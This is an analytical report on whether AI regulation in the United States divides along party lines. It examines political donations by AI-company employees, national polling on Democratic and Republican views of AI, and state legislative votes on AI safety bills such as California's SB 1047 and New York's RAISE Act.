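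Brockman does not speak for all of OpenAI's leadership. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $7,000 to the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who introduced an AI security bill this year, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000. According to OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, the company itself had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee.

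Anthropic has a political action committee called AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported in April that employees would fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 each per year, and that it would donate to candidates from both parties. Many large corporations have similar committees, so employees' gifts to AnthroPAC reveal less about their own politics than gifts to candidates they chose themselves.

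### A few large donors

At each company, very few people gave most of the money. Transformer's *Anthropic*, another page of the tracker, lists $5.29 million in personal gifts to AI-related committees and candidates. Amodei and five colleagues gave about $4.1 million of it (78 percent). Two of the five each gave more than half a million dollars to a single committee. At Google DeepMind, one software engineer's gift to Public First made up 78 percent of the $320,000 that Mission Local counted in all federal races. Three people gave about 70 percent of the OpenAI staff money in the table.

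The number of donors can mislead, as OpenAI employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance show. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current employees had given the group more than $215,000. Two of them seem to have given $205,000 of that, so the other five probably gave about $10,000 between them.

A broader group of smaller donors gives directly to campaigns, where the law limits each person to $3,500 per candidate per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. Half of them gave $6,500 or less, while the top three together gave about $285,000, nearly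 a third of the money. OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there appeared to have safety-related jobs.

These figures contain some errors because filings sometimes list the wrong employer. One person with $17,500 in donations was listed under OpenAI, though they had left for Anthropic in 2024. Transformer is also connected to the donors it counted, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose employees gave to Bores and Wiener too. But anyone can check the totals against the FEC's records.

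The more serious difficulty is that donors are not a representative sample of staff. AI companies pay well enough for an employee to give $7,000 several times over, and many of the donors know one another or read the same forums. Discussions on LessWrong urged readers to support particular candidates, including the two who received the most from Anthropic's employees. Political scientist Zhao Li told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions", with the money and presumably the job security to act on them. Conservatives may again be undercounted, and foreign employees without permanent residence cannot legally give. Seventy donors who agree with one another are good evidence that Anthropic has an organized pro-regulation group, but they are weak evidence of what the median engineer there thinks.

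### Gifts to a party and gifts to a cause

Every candidate on Transformer's list of direct gifts from Anthropic employees was a Democrat. Together they received about $780,000, most of which went to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a congressional candidate in Colorado.

The recipients' party is a poor guide to why people gave. Bores was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that a Democrat was going to win anyway, so a donor who cared mainly about helping the party had better places to send the money. The same is true of Wiener in San Francisco. Both candidates stood out for their work on AI laws. Still, people who already vote Democratic find it easier to support a Democrat who writes AI bills, and these gifts can't show how many of the donors would do the same for a Republican.

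A few donors have supported Republicans on the same grounds. Public First runs a separate super PAC for each party. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May 2026 and had earlier left OpenAI over its approach to safety, gave $100,000 to each. A colleague gave another $5,000 to the Republican committee, so Anthropic's staff gave it slightly more than they gave the Democratic one. Most of the staff's money, however, went to Public First itself. Mission Local reports that in 2026 Public First, though bipartisan, mainly backed Bores, who was running against other Democrats.

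Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in July over its contract with the Pentagon, accounted for at least half of the DeepMind money that went to Wiener. Turner told Mission Local that he donated partly because AI companies have no legal duty to report security breaches to the federal government, a policy argument that a Republican could also make.

At the state level, Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering AI safety rules (Beale 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). The timing suggests an interest in the rules, though people also give to state campaigns for other reasons.

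Not all of this giving is necessarily about AI. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker follows a chosen set of committees with known ties to the AI industry, so it is bound to include many AI-related gifts and can't show the overall balance between the parties. Transformer's separate count of direct gifts is more informative. By the end of March, Bores and Wiener had received about $300,000 of the $880,000 from Anthropic employees, or roughly a third. The rest went to other campaigns, and much of it may have been ordinary party giving.

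The tracker's Anthropic page also omits the largest known Republican gift from inside the company. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, found the Blackburn gift in state records, which the FEC's database doesn't cover. Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans. Shultz links the change to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. If so, it would be closer to lobbying than to a change in his political views. But a Wall Street Journal profile called Brown a Republican, and outsiders can't tell how much of the giving is tactical. Even the gift to Blackburn could be about policy, since she is one of the Republicans who have pressed for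 rules to protect children online.

### The 99.8 percent figure

In March 2026 the right-wing news site Breitbart reported that 99.8 percent of $200 million given by Anthropic's "donors" had gone to Democrats. The company's employees, whom readers could easily take to be these donors, have given far less. The personal gifts on Transformer's list, which include the large checks of 2026, total $5.29 million.

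The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, applies the same 99.8 percent to two different sets of donations. The summary of *The $43 Billion Machine* applies it to more than $611 million in political giving by "Effective Altruist megadonors" and people connected with Anthropic. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz alone accounts for $135 million. The other megadonors include Reid Hoffman, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud. But in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applies the percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

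These are very different groups of people, so they are very unlikely to have given exactly the same share to Democrats. More likely, someone summarizing the report attributed one group's number to the other. Neither version gives a total of $200 million, so it is also unclear whether Breitbart's figure came from the same analysis.

The total in the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* includes donations by the company's chief executive, board members and investors, but not ordinary employees. Moskovitz, an early investor, had given $38 million to one super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Hastings had given Democrats more than $20 million before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025. Bankman-Fried, a main early backer who invested $500 million in the company, had given $5.6 million to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign. Amodei, the chief executive, had given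 Democrats about $214,000, roughly 0.1 percent of the total.

Totals like these show that several of the Democratic Party's biggest donors have invested in Anthropic or sit on its board. That is fair to raise about the company's connections, but it is almost no evidence about its employees, and little about AI safety. Saunders counts Hoffman, for example, among the Democrats who favor AI, which makes him an unlikely member of a network that supposedly wants to hold it back.

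The 99.8 percent figure is also out of date for founders and employees alone. Brown's $250,000 and the $105,000 that staff gave to Public First's Republican committee come to $355,000, which would be 0.2 percent of the total only if the total were about $178 million. The total could not be that large without the megadonors. *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026), a New York Post column, still applied the figure to Anthropic's "board, founders and employees" in November, a month after Shultz had reported on Brown.

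Anthropic's employees do give overwhelmingly to Democrats when they donate directly to federal candidates, as the people who repeat the figure claim. But those people are wrong to attribute other people's money to the employees and to treat the employees' party preference as unusual.

### Party and policy inside the companies

Most technology workers who donate give to Democrats. Pardes and Burke reported in The Information in 2022 that 15 percent of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta were going to Republicans that cycle, up from 5 percent in 2020 and 8 percent in 2018. None of those companies is known mainly for AI safety. An Anthropic researcher who gives only to Democrats donates much like an engineer who works on search or advertising, and shares the politics of most people in Silicon Valley's affluent cities.

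Google employs both safety researchers and many people who have nothing to do with AI, so its employees' donations allow a comparison within a single firm. Transformer lists about $274,000 in gifts by Google employees to AI-related candidates. About $19,000, or 7 percent, went to Republicans. Six people, most of them senior executives, gave nearly all of that to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. One of them, Kent Walker, gave equal amounts to Ricketts and to Haley Stevens, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. Companies that want a hearing from both parties often give this way. Software engineers and research scientists on the list gave to Democrats, whether or not they worked on safety.

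Some of those gifts probably had little to do with AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat on the party's left, received 46 gifts from Google employees, more than Bores or Wiener did. Many were small, and El-Sayed's supporters had other reasons to give.

Among the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, party does not consistently match views on AI policy. At Anthropic, Amodei endorsed Harris and wants stricter rules, while Brown, a co-founder, gives to Republicans. At OpenAI, Brockman funds both a pro-Trump super PAC and a network that fights state AI laws, as the left–right account would predict. Altman gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign, according to the Washington Examiner, yet OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed Wiener's first AI safety bill. Four executives are too few to prove a pattern, but judging by their donations, they include a Democrat and a Republican at each company.

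The disagreement over regulation is much easier to see. OpenAI's president was spending tens of millions of dollars against AI regulation, while the company's employees who gave to AI-related committees gave to those that supported it. Some of these employees gave in a congressional race where the president was funding the opposing side. There is no sign that these donors differed from their colleagues in party, and the safety researchers in the AE Studio survey were, if anything, less uniformly progressive than effective altruists in other fields.

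Engineers who oppose AI regulation but vote Democratic, as most of the 2017 founders did, hardly appear in these records. They have little reason to give to Leading the Future when Brockman and a few investors can fund it alone, and a gift to Harris would look the same as one from a safety researcher. Because donations reveal the views of staff who favor regulation but, among its opponents, only those of the very rich, the divide may look more like one between Democratic employees and Republican billionaires than it is.

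## What Democratic and Republican voters think about AI

Few people donate, so donations are weak evidence of how the wider public sees AI. National polls are better evidence, and they only partly support the second claim, that party predicts what voters think. In September 2026, Democrats were over 20 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, or to think AI was developing too fast. But Republicans were the more worried party as recently as 2023, and large majorities of both parties now want safety put before innovation.

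Polls on AI often mix how much people worry about the technology, whether they want the government to regulate it, and whether they trust the regulators. A Republican may worry a lot about AI and still dislike federal rules, while a Democrat may want strict rules but not trust the Trump administration to write them. The partisan gap differs greatly across these three attitudes, so the parties can look far apart or nearly identical depending on what a poll asks.

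### Worry about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. This is the wording from June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

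The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Republican share was 50 percent in June 2025, down nine points from 2023, which implies a 2023 figure of 59 percent. The Republican share was therefore about 13 points higher than the Democratic share in 2023 and one point lower in 2025, a difference indistinguishable from zero in a survey of 5,023 people. Of this 14-point change, nine points came from Republicans becoming less worried and five from Democrats becoming more worried.

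This change barely shows in the national totals, which were 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025, because the movements in the two parties nearly canceled out. The earlier increase, between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, happened in both parties. Worry among Democrats rose by 15 points. Since 37 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited in 2021, the figure for Republicans that year must have been about 43 percent, so their worry rose by roughly as much.

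In June 2026, the national share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was again 52 percent. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke the answers down by age and found another reversal. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Young Americans lean Democratic, so some of this may reflect the party shift. But the share barely changed among people over 65, who do not lean Democratic (61 percent in 2023 and 59 percent in 2026), which is hard to explain by party alone.

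Expected job losses give young people another reason to worry. In the same survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Among all adults, the share rose from 64 to 71 percent.

### Three polls from September 2026

Pollsters asked several questions about AI within two weeks in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Opinion is unlikely to have changed much in that time, so large differences in the partisan gap from one question to another probably come mainly from what the pollsters asked, and less from whom they asked.

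According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The following week, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a third survey, *Trump and AI* (2026), 1,007 likely voters answered questions about their own priorities and about the president.

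| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | −36 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of the presidency (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 77% | −73 |

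The gaps on risk and pace are much too large to be sampling error, but the seven-point gap on safety could be, because the survey's margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

The YouGov gap may exaggerate the disagreement between the parties, because it counts only people who chose "very serious". It leaves out people who consider the risks real but moderate. If many Republicans hold that view, the parties differ more in how much they worry about AI than in whether they worry. The question about pace can also miss people who worry about AI but don't want it slowed. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, said she expected people to overuse AI and lose personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

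Age can't explain much of these gaps either. Suppose that people under 30 make up 25 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans, and that they are 20 points more likely than everyone else to think AI is moving too fast. That 10-point difference in their share of each party would produce a partisan gap of only two points. Education could matter more, since college graduates have moved towards the Democrats, but the published results of these polls don't compare Democrats and Republicans with the same schooling.

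### Whether the gap on worry is new

Pew's figures and the September polls don't show that the gap grew from 1 point in June 2025 to more than 20 points in September 2026, because the questions differ. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and lets them choose both equally, which 37 percent did in June 2026. The AP-NORC question is about pace. Some Democrats who think AI is moving too fast may also be excited about it, and they could choose the middle answer on Pew's question.

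If the party gap on Pew's own question had reached 22 points by June 2026 while the national total stayed at 52 percent, about 63 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans would have been more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned would have risen by 12 points among Democrats and fallen by 9 among Republicans in a single year, a larger shift than in the previous two years combined. This is possible, given how much more prominent AI became in politics. But questions about pace and serious risk might also have divided the parties in 2025.

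Even questions about the same subject are hard to compare. When Pew also asked about the pace of AI in February 2026, about two-thirds of adults said it was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), close to AP-NORC's 64 percent in September. But only 2 percent of Pew's respondents said "too slowly", compared with 8 percent of AP-NORC's, and about one in five said the pace was about right, compared with about one in four. Pro-AI opinion therefore seems larger in AP-NORC's later poll, but nearly a fifth of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, so the difference need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

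Democrats and Republicans differ less on other questions about their worries over AI. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll, a survey about corporate reputations, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, according to The Washington Times (2026). That eight-point gap is about a third of the YouGov gap on serious risks. Republicans may dismiss general warnings about AI more easily than threats to their own pay.

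The 22-point gap between the parties on the pace of AI is substantial but ordinary for American politics. The gap on business regulation was the same size in 2017, before AI was a political issue. In that year's survey comparing technology founders with the public, about 60 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans chose a statement in favor of regulating business tightly. On taxing the wealthy to fund social programs, the gap was 27 points. All three gaps are far smaller than the 73-point gap in approval of Trump.

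### What voters want the government to do

In polls, the parties are closest on the aims of AI policy. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported each aim. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little about AI.

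Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers about promoting technological innovation, even though politicians argue about it in partisan terms. About half of all adults considered it highly important. In *Trump and AI*, only 18 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats ranked innovation above safety.

Voters disagree more when an AI issue involves an older political dispute. According to Ortutay and Sanders, Democrats were more likely to say that the government should minimize environmental harm from AI, while Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among state legislators. A debate about a data center's water use would probably divide voters more than a debate about keeping AI under human control, even if both led to the same restrictions on the same company.

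Agreement on aims is weaker evidence of support for regulation than it may appear. Almost everyone would tell a pollster that AI should stay under human control. Political scientists call this a valence issue, one on which nearly everyone wants the same result and the parties compete over who can deliver it. Voters who agree on the result may still disagree about a licensing system, a liability law or a ban on state rules once they learn its drawbacks and who supports it. The answers on safety and innovation are a little more informative, because respondents had to choose between two things they might want. But the question didn't specify how much innovation they would have to give up, which would be clearer with a specific bill.

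### Trust in the government to regulate

Trust in the government divides the parties more clearly, and it seems to depend on who is president. The table uses Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which compares answers to the same questions from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
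|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

Democrats' confidence in federal regulators fell by 20 points while Republicans' rose by nine, a 29-point shift that left Republicans the more confident party. Good Morning America (2026) suggested that the change of president might be the reason. Nothing about the technology itself would explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

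Voters may still have been judging policy as well as party. The Trump administration reversed some of Biden's federal oversight and emphasized deregulation, so Democrats who want strict rules have a practical reason to doubt that the government will write them. This explains Republicans' greater confidence less well, since most of them also say they put safety first. But the question was about regulating "effectively", and a Republican who fears overly strict rules might consider light regulation effective. Pollsters could separate the two explanations only if a president changed AI policy while in office, or if a new president from the other party kept the old policy.

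Anderson and Bishop report that in a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A general distrust of regulators or a belief that AI is too difficult to regulate can't explain why more Democrats trusted the EU than their own government. Majorities of both parties distrusted China (73 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans).

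The EU figures don't prove that trust depends on which party holds the presidency, because Republicans may dislike the EU for reasons unrelated to AI and Democrats may like it for its stricter technology laws. If trust does depend on the party in power, Americans' answers about their own government should reverse again under a Democratic president, while their answers about the EU should change much less. The March 2025 figures don't belong in the table, because that survey asked about trust and the table reports confidence.

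Despite these reversals, most people in both parties had little or no confidence in either year that the government would regulate AI effectively. That included 54 percent of Democrats in 2024 and 61 percent of Republicans in 2026, when their own parties held the White House.

Many voters are unsure which party would do better on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side. Wanting regulation does not always lead voters to favor the Democrats, who are more closely associated with it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to AI regulation, but added, "I don’t think the Democrats would do a better job per se."

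### Trust in AI companies

As with the government, Democrats lost confidence in companies and Republicans gained it, though the shifts were smaller. In 2024 the parties gave nearly identical answers about whether American companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to doubt it. The shifts again offset each other nationally, and the overall share who doubted it was 59 percent in both years.

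Voters may have started to associate the industry with Trump after some of its best-known figures backed him. The Axios Harris reputation ratings show a similar shift. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to the Washington Times. The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X.

The article's description of Democrats as having almost no favorable view of AI companies is too strong. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. A wider gap between scores also doesn't show how much each party moved. And people rate X and Meta for many reasons besides AI. A Democrat may give X a low score because of its owner, Elon Musk.

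Anthropic, which the poll included for the first time in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th among the 100 companies in the poll, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. If Republicans adopted the president's view of each company, Anthropic should have been much less popular with them than with Democrats. But few voters may have heard about the dispute, and without an earlier rating there is no way to tell whether it changed anyone's opinion.

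### Whether voters follow their party's leaders

Political scientists usually use party-cue experiments to test whether voters follow politicians. Researchers describe the same policy to everyone, but tell a randomly chosen group that Trump, for instance, supports it. Because the group is chosen at random, any difference in support beyond sampling error must come from the endorsement. Good experiments of this kind on AI policy are lacking, so there is no reliable estimate of how much an endorsement from Trump or a leading Democrat would change voters' support for a particular AI rule.

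The September polls are weaker evidence, but they suggest that Republican voters have only partly followed Trump. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but a majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In *Trump and AI*, 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 28 percent thought Trump did, and 42 percent thought he put innovation first.

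This disagreement hasn't turned many Republicans against Trump's AI policy. They approved of it by 40 to 18 percent, with 42 percent unsure. Nearly twice as many approved of his presidency as a whole, so many of his supporters had not formed a view of his record on AI. They might adopt his position once they hear more about it, or find that they disagree with him. A party-cue experiment could help show which is likelier. Their uncertainty helps explain why the gap on Trump's handling of AI is only half as large as the gap on his presidency.

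Democrats and Republicans divide most clearly so far over whom to trust with AI. Repeated survey questions show a partisan gap in trust in both the government and AI companies. The gap over the government reversed after the White House changed hands, which suggests that voters were partly judging the president. Democrats are also more alarmed than Republicans about the risks and pace of AI. It is too early to say whether that difference is growing, because no pollster has published both parties' answers to the same question often enough since Trump returned to office. For now, a legislator of either party who votes for stricter AI safety rules is probably not going against most of that party's voters.

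## California's SB 1047 and the votes on state AI laws

State legislators have voted on far more AI bills than Congress has, so their roll calls are the best test of the third claim, that legislators vote on AI by party. The most famous, California's SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 mainly on Democratic votes, but leading Democrats in Congress opposed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it. On other AI bills, the parties have sometimes voted together and sometimes split, depending largely on what the bill required of businesses.

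### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its central requirement, according to Fortune (2024), was that developers take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill also required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules. The bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power for training, according to the law firm Proskauer.

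Legislators amended the bill ten times, five times in each chamber, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The most important changes came in August, after months of complaints from the industry. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to regulators. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

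Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, this argument supports a broader law, which most of the bill's opponents would have opposed more strongly. The message is therefore weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill, and he had also heard for weeks from companies that employ many Californians.

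### Supporters and opponents

| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic politicians | Scott Wiener and most Democrats in the legislature | Representatives Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna; San Francisco mayor London Breed |
| Technology figures who backed Trump in 2024 | Elon Musk | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| AI companies | Anthropic, cautiously, after the August amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
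| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng |
| Organized groups | The Center for AI Safety Action Fund; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the National Organization for Women | The California Chamber of Commerce |

Every row of the table has people on both sides, except that organized labor and organized business took their usual opposing sides. Musk endorsed the bill six weeks after he endorsed Trump. Pelosi, a former Democratic speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed, and eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought it focused too much on hypothetical dangers and would hurt developers who publish their models openly. OpenAI wanted the federal government to write such rules and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of the state.

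Some of these people had other reasons for their positions. Musk owns an AI company that competes with OpenAI, though he had called for AI regulation for years. Pelosi represents San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, and Wiener was widely expected to run for her seat. But self-interest doesn't make this a left–right dispute, because if Democrats from technology districts side with their local industry, the party is splitting by geography.

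The companies' positions also don't reflect the disagreement among their staff. Wiener's office wrote in a press release on the California State Senate website that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. Wiener was not a neutral source, but the claim is consistent with later donations at OpenAI, where the employees who gave to AI-related causes favored regulation.

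### How the legislature voted

LegiScan's *Votes* records that the Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, with seven members not voting. At most one Republican voted no, but the total doesn't show whether any voted yes, because Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats. LegiScan labels SB 1047 a "partisan bill" because the site classifies bills by their sponsors, and all four were Democrats.

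The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting. (Fortune's early report had 41 to 9. Members must have added or changed votes afterwards, as the Assembly often lets them do.) The 48 supporters, whom FastDemocracy lists by name, were 46 of the chamber's 62 Democrats and two of its 17 Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. About a quarter of the Democrats and 15 Republicans voted against the bill or did not vote.

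The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9. The Senate had nine Republicans at the time, including one who had switched from the Democratic Party that month. Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan. If that is right, at least one Republican voted yes, so at least one of the nine no votes came from a Democrat.

Opposition to SB 1047 grew as amendments weakened it. No senator voted against the bill in committee in the spring, and Assembly committees passed it 8–0 in June, 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August. California legislators are often lenient in first votes because a bill still has to pass the other chamber, and that may explain part of the change. But the industry's campaign also peaked that summer. If legislators had been reacting only to the text, the August amendments should have won some of them over.

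The legislature never voted to override the veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly. Democrats had more than enough members, but so many of them did not support SB 1047 that it had passed the Assembly six votes short of two-thirds.

### Why California is a weak test of partisanship

A bill can pass by a wide margin whether or not the vote splits along party lines. In a chamber of 62 Democrats and 17 Republicans, a bill that every Democrat supports and every Republican opposes passes with 78 percent of the vote. So does a bill that 78 percent of each party supports. A news report would describe both votes as a landslide, although only the first divides the parties.

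The majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and they have little reason to schedule one that splits their own members. The minority party's votes are more informative. Republicans in Sacramento can't block a Democratic bill, so they lose nothing by voting against it, and one who votes for it usually likes it or sees no harm in it. Laws in states that Republicans control are better evidence still, because Republicans there choose the subject and write the text.

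The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) lists votes on AI bills alongside votes on the other bills that passed in September 2025, at the end of the session, which provide a baseline. SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier AI, passed 29–8, as did bills on transit funding in the Bay Area, employees' legal rights and changes of name or gender marker. SB 7, which restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire people, passed 28–9. SB 11, aimed at the use of AI to imitate people, passed 37–0.

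The summary gives vote totals but not a breakdown by party. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, though, and the repeated 29–8 votes look like ordinary party-line votes. If so, Republicans treated SB 53 much as they treated any other new rule from the Democratic majority. They also voted for a different kind of AI bill the same night.

The *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) records that SB 57, which concerned a report on data centers and electricity costs, passed the California State Assembly 57–18. All 18 opponents were Republicans, and only one Republican, James Gallagher, voted yes. A few hours later the Assembly voted 77–0 for a bill to protect children online by having app stores pass on users' ages. The second vote shows how little Republicans resist a technology rule when its subject is children's safety, though the bill wasn't about AI.

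SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Companies must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they need not hire auditors. Republican opposition in the state Senate still hardly changed, with nine votes against SB 1047 and eight against SB 53.

### Votes in other states

New York's RAISE Act has much the same purpose as SB 1047 and SB 53. The state Senate passed it 58–1 in June 2025, when Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. The Assembly passed it with 119 votes, at least 16 of them from Republicans, and more than twenty members voted no. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

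Most Republican senators in New York supported the RAISE Act, which makes it a poor example of a partisan law, although some may have given it little thought because legislators vote on hundreds of bills in the last days of a session. The Trump administration has since cited the act as a "woke" blue-state law in its effort to override state AI rules. The Institute for Family Studies disputes that description in a memo.

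Republican legislatures have also regulated AI. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to legislate on the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Jacobson and colleagues report that Greg Chaney, the Republican sponsor of the bill (HB 118), first wanted to require proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents doubted that there was any racial bias, or argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then dropped that requirement but kept one that let the public inspect how the tools work, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed this version unanimously.

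In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first proposed a broad bill requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. The version that became law in 2025, HB 149, bans AI built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that unequal results alone don't prove intent. It also bans systems meant to encourage suicide or produce sexual images of children. It passed both chambers with almost no opposition, so in Texas, as in Idaho, members of both parties could agree on an AI law once it no longer required companies or agencies to show that their systems treated racial groups equally.

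Illinois moved in the opposite direction, from bipartisan support for regulating AI in hiring to some Republican opposition. In 2019 both parties supported requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze a video interview. Two years later an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, although it set no penalties and a Republican spoke for it in committee.

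| Bill | Majority party | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Republican | Public access to pretrial risk tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Democratic | Notice and consent for AI in job interviews | Bipartisan support |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Democratic | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Democratic | Care, audits and liability for the largest models | Assembly 48–16; two Republicans in favor |
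| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Democratic | Safety plans and incident reports for the largest models | Senate 58–1; at least 17 Republicans in favor |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Republican | Bans on specific harmful uses | Almost no opposition |
| California SB 57 (2025) | Democratic | Report on data centers' electricity costs | Assembly 57–18; one Republican in favor |

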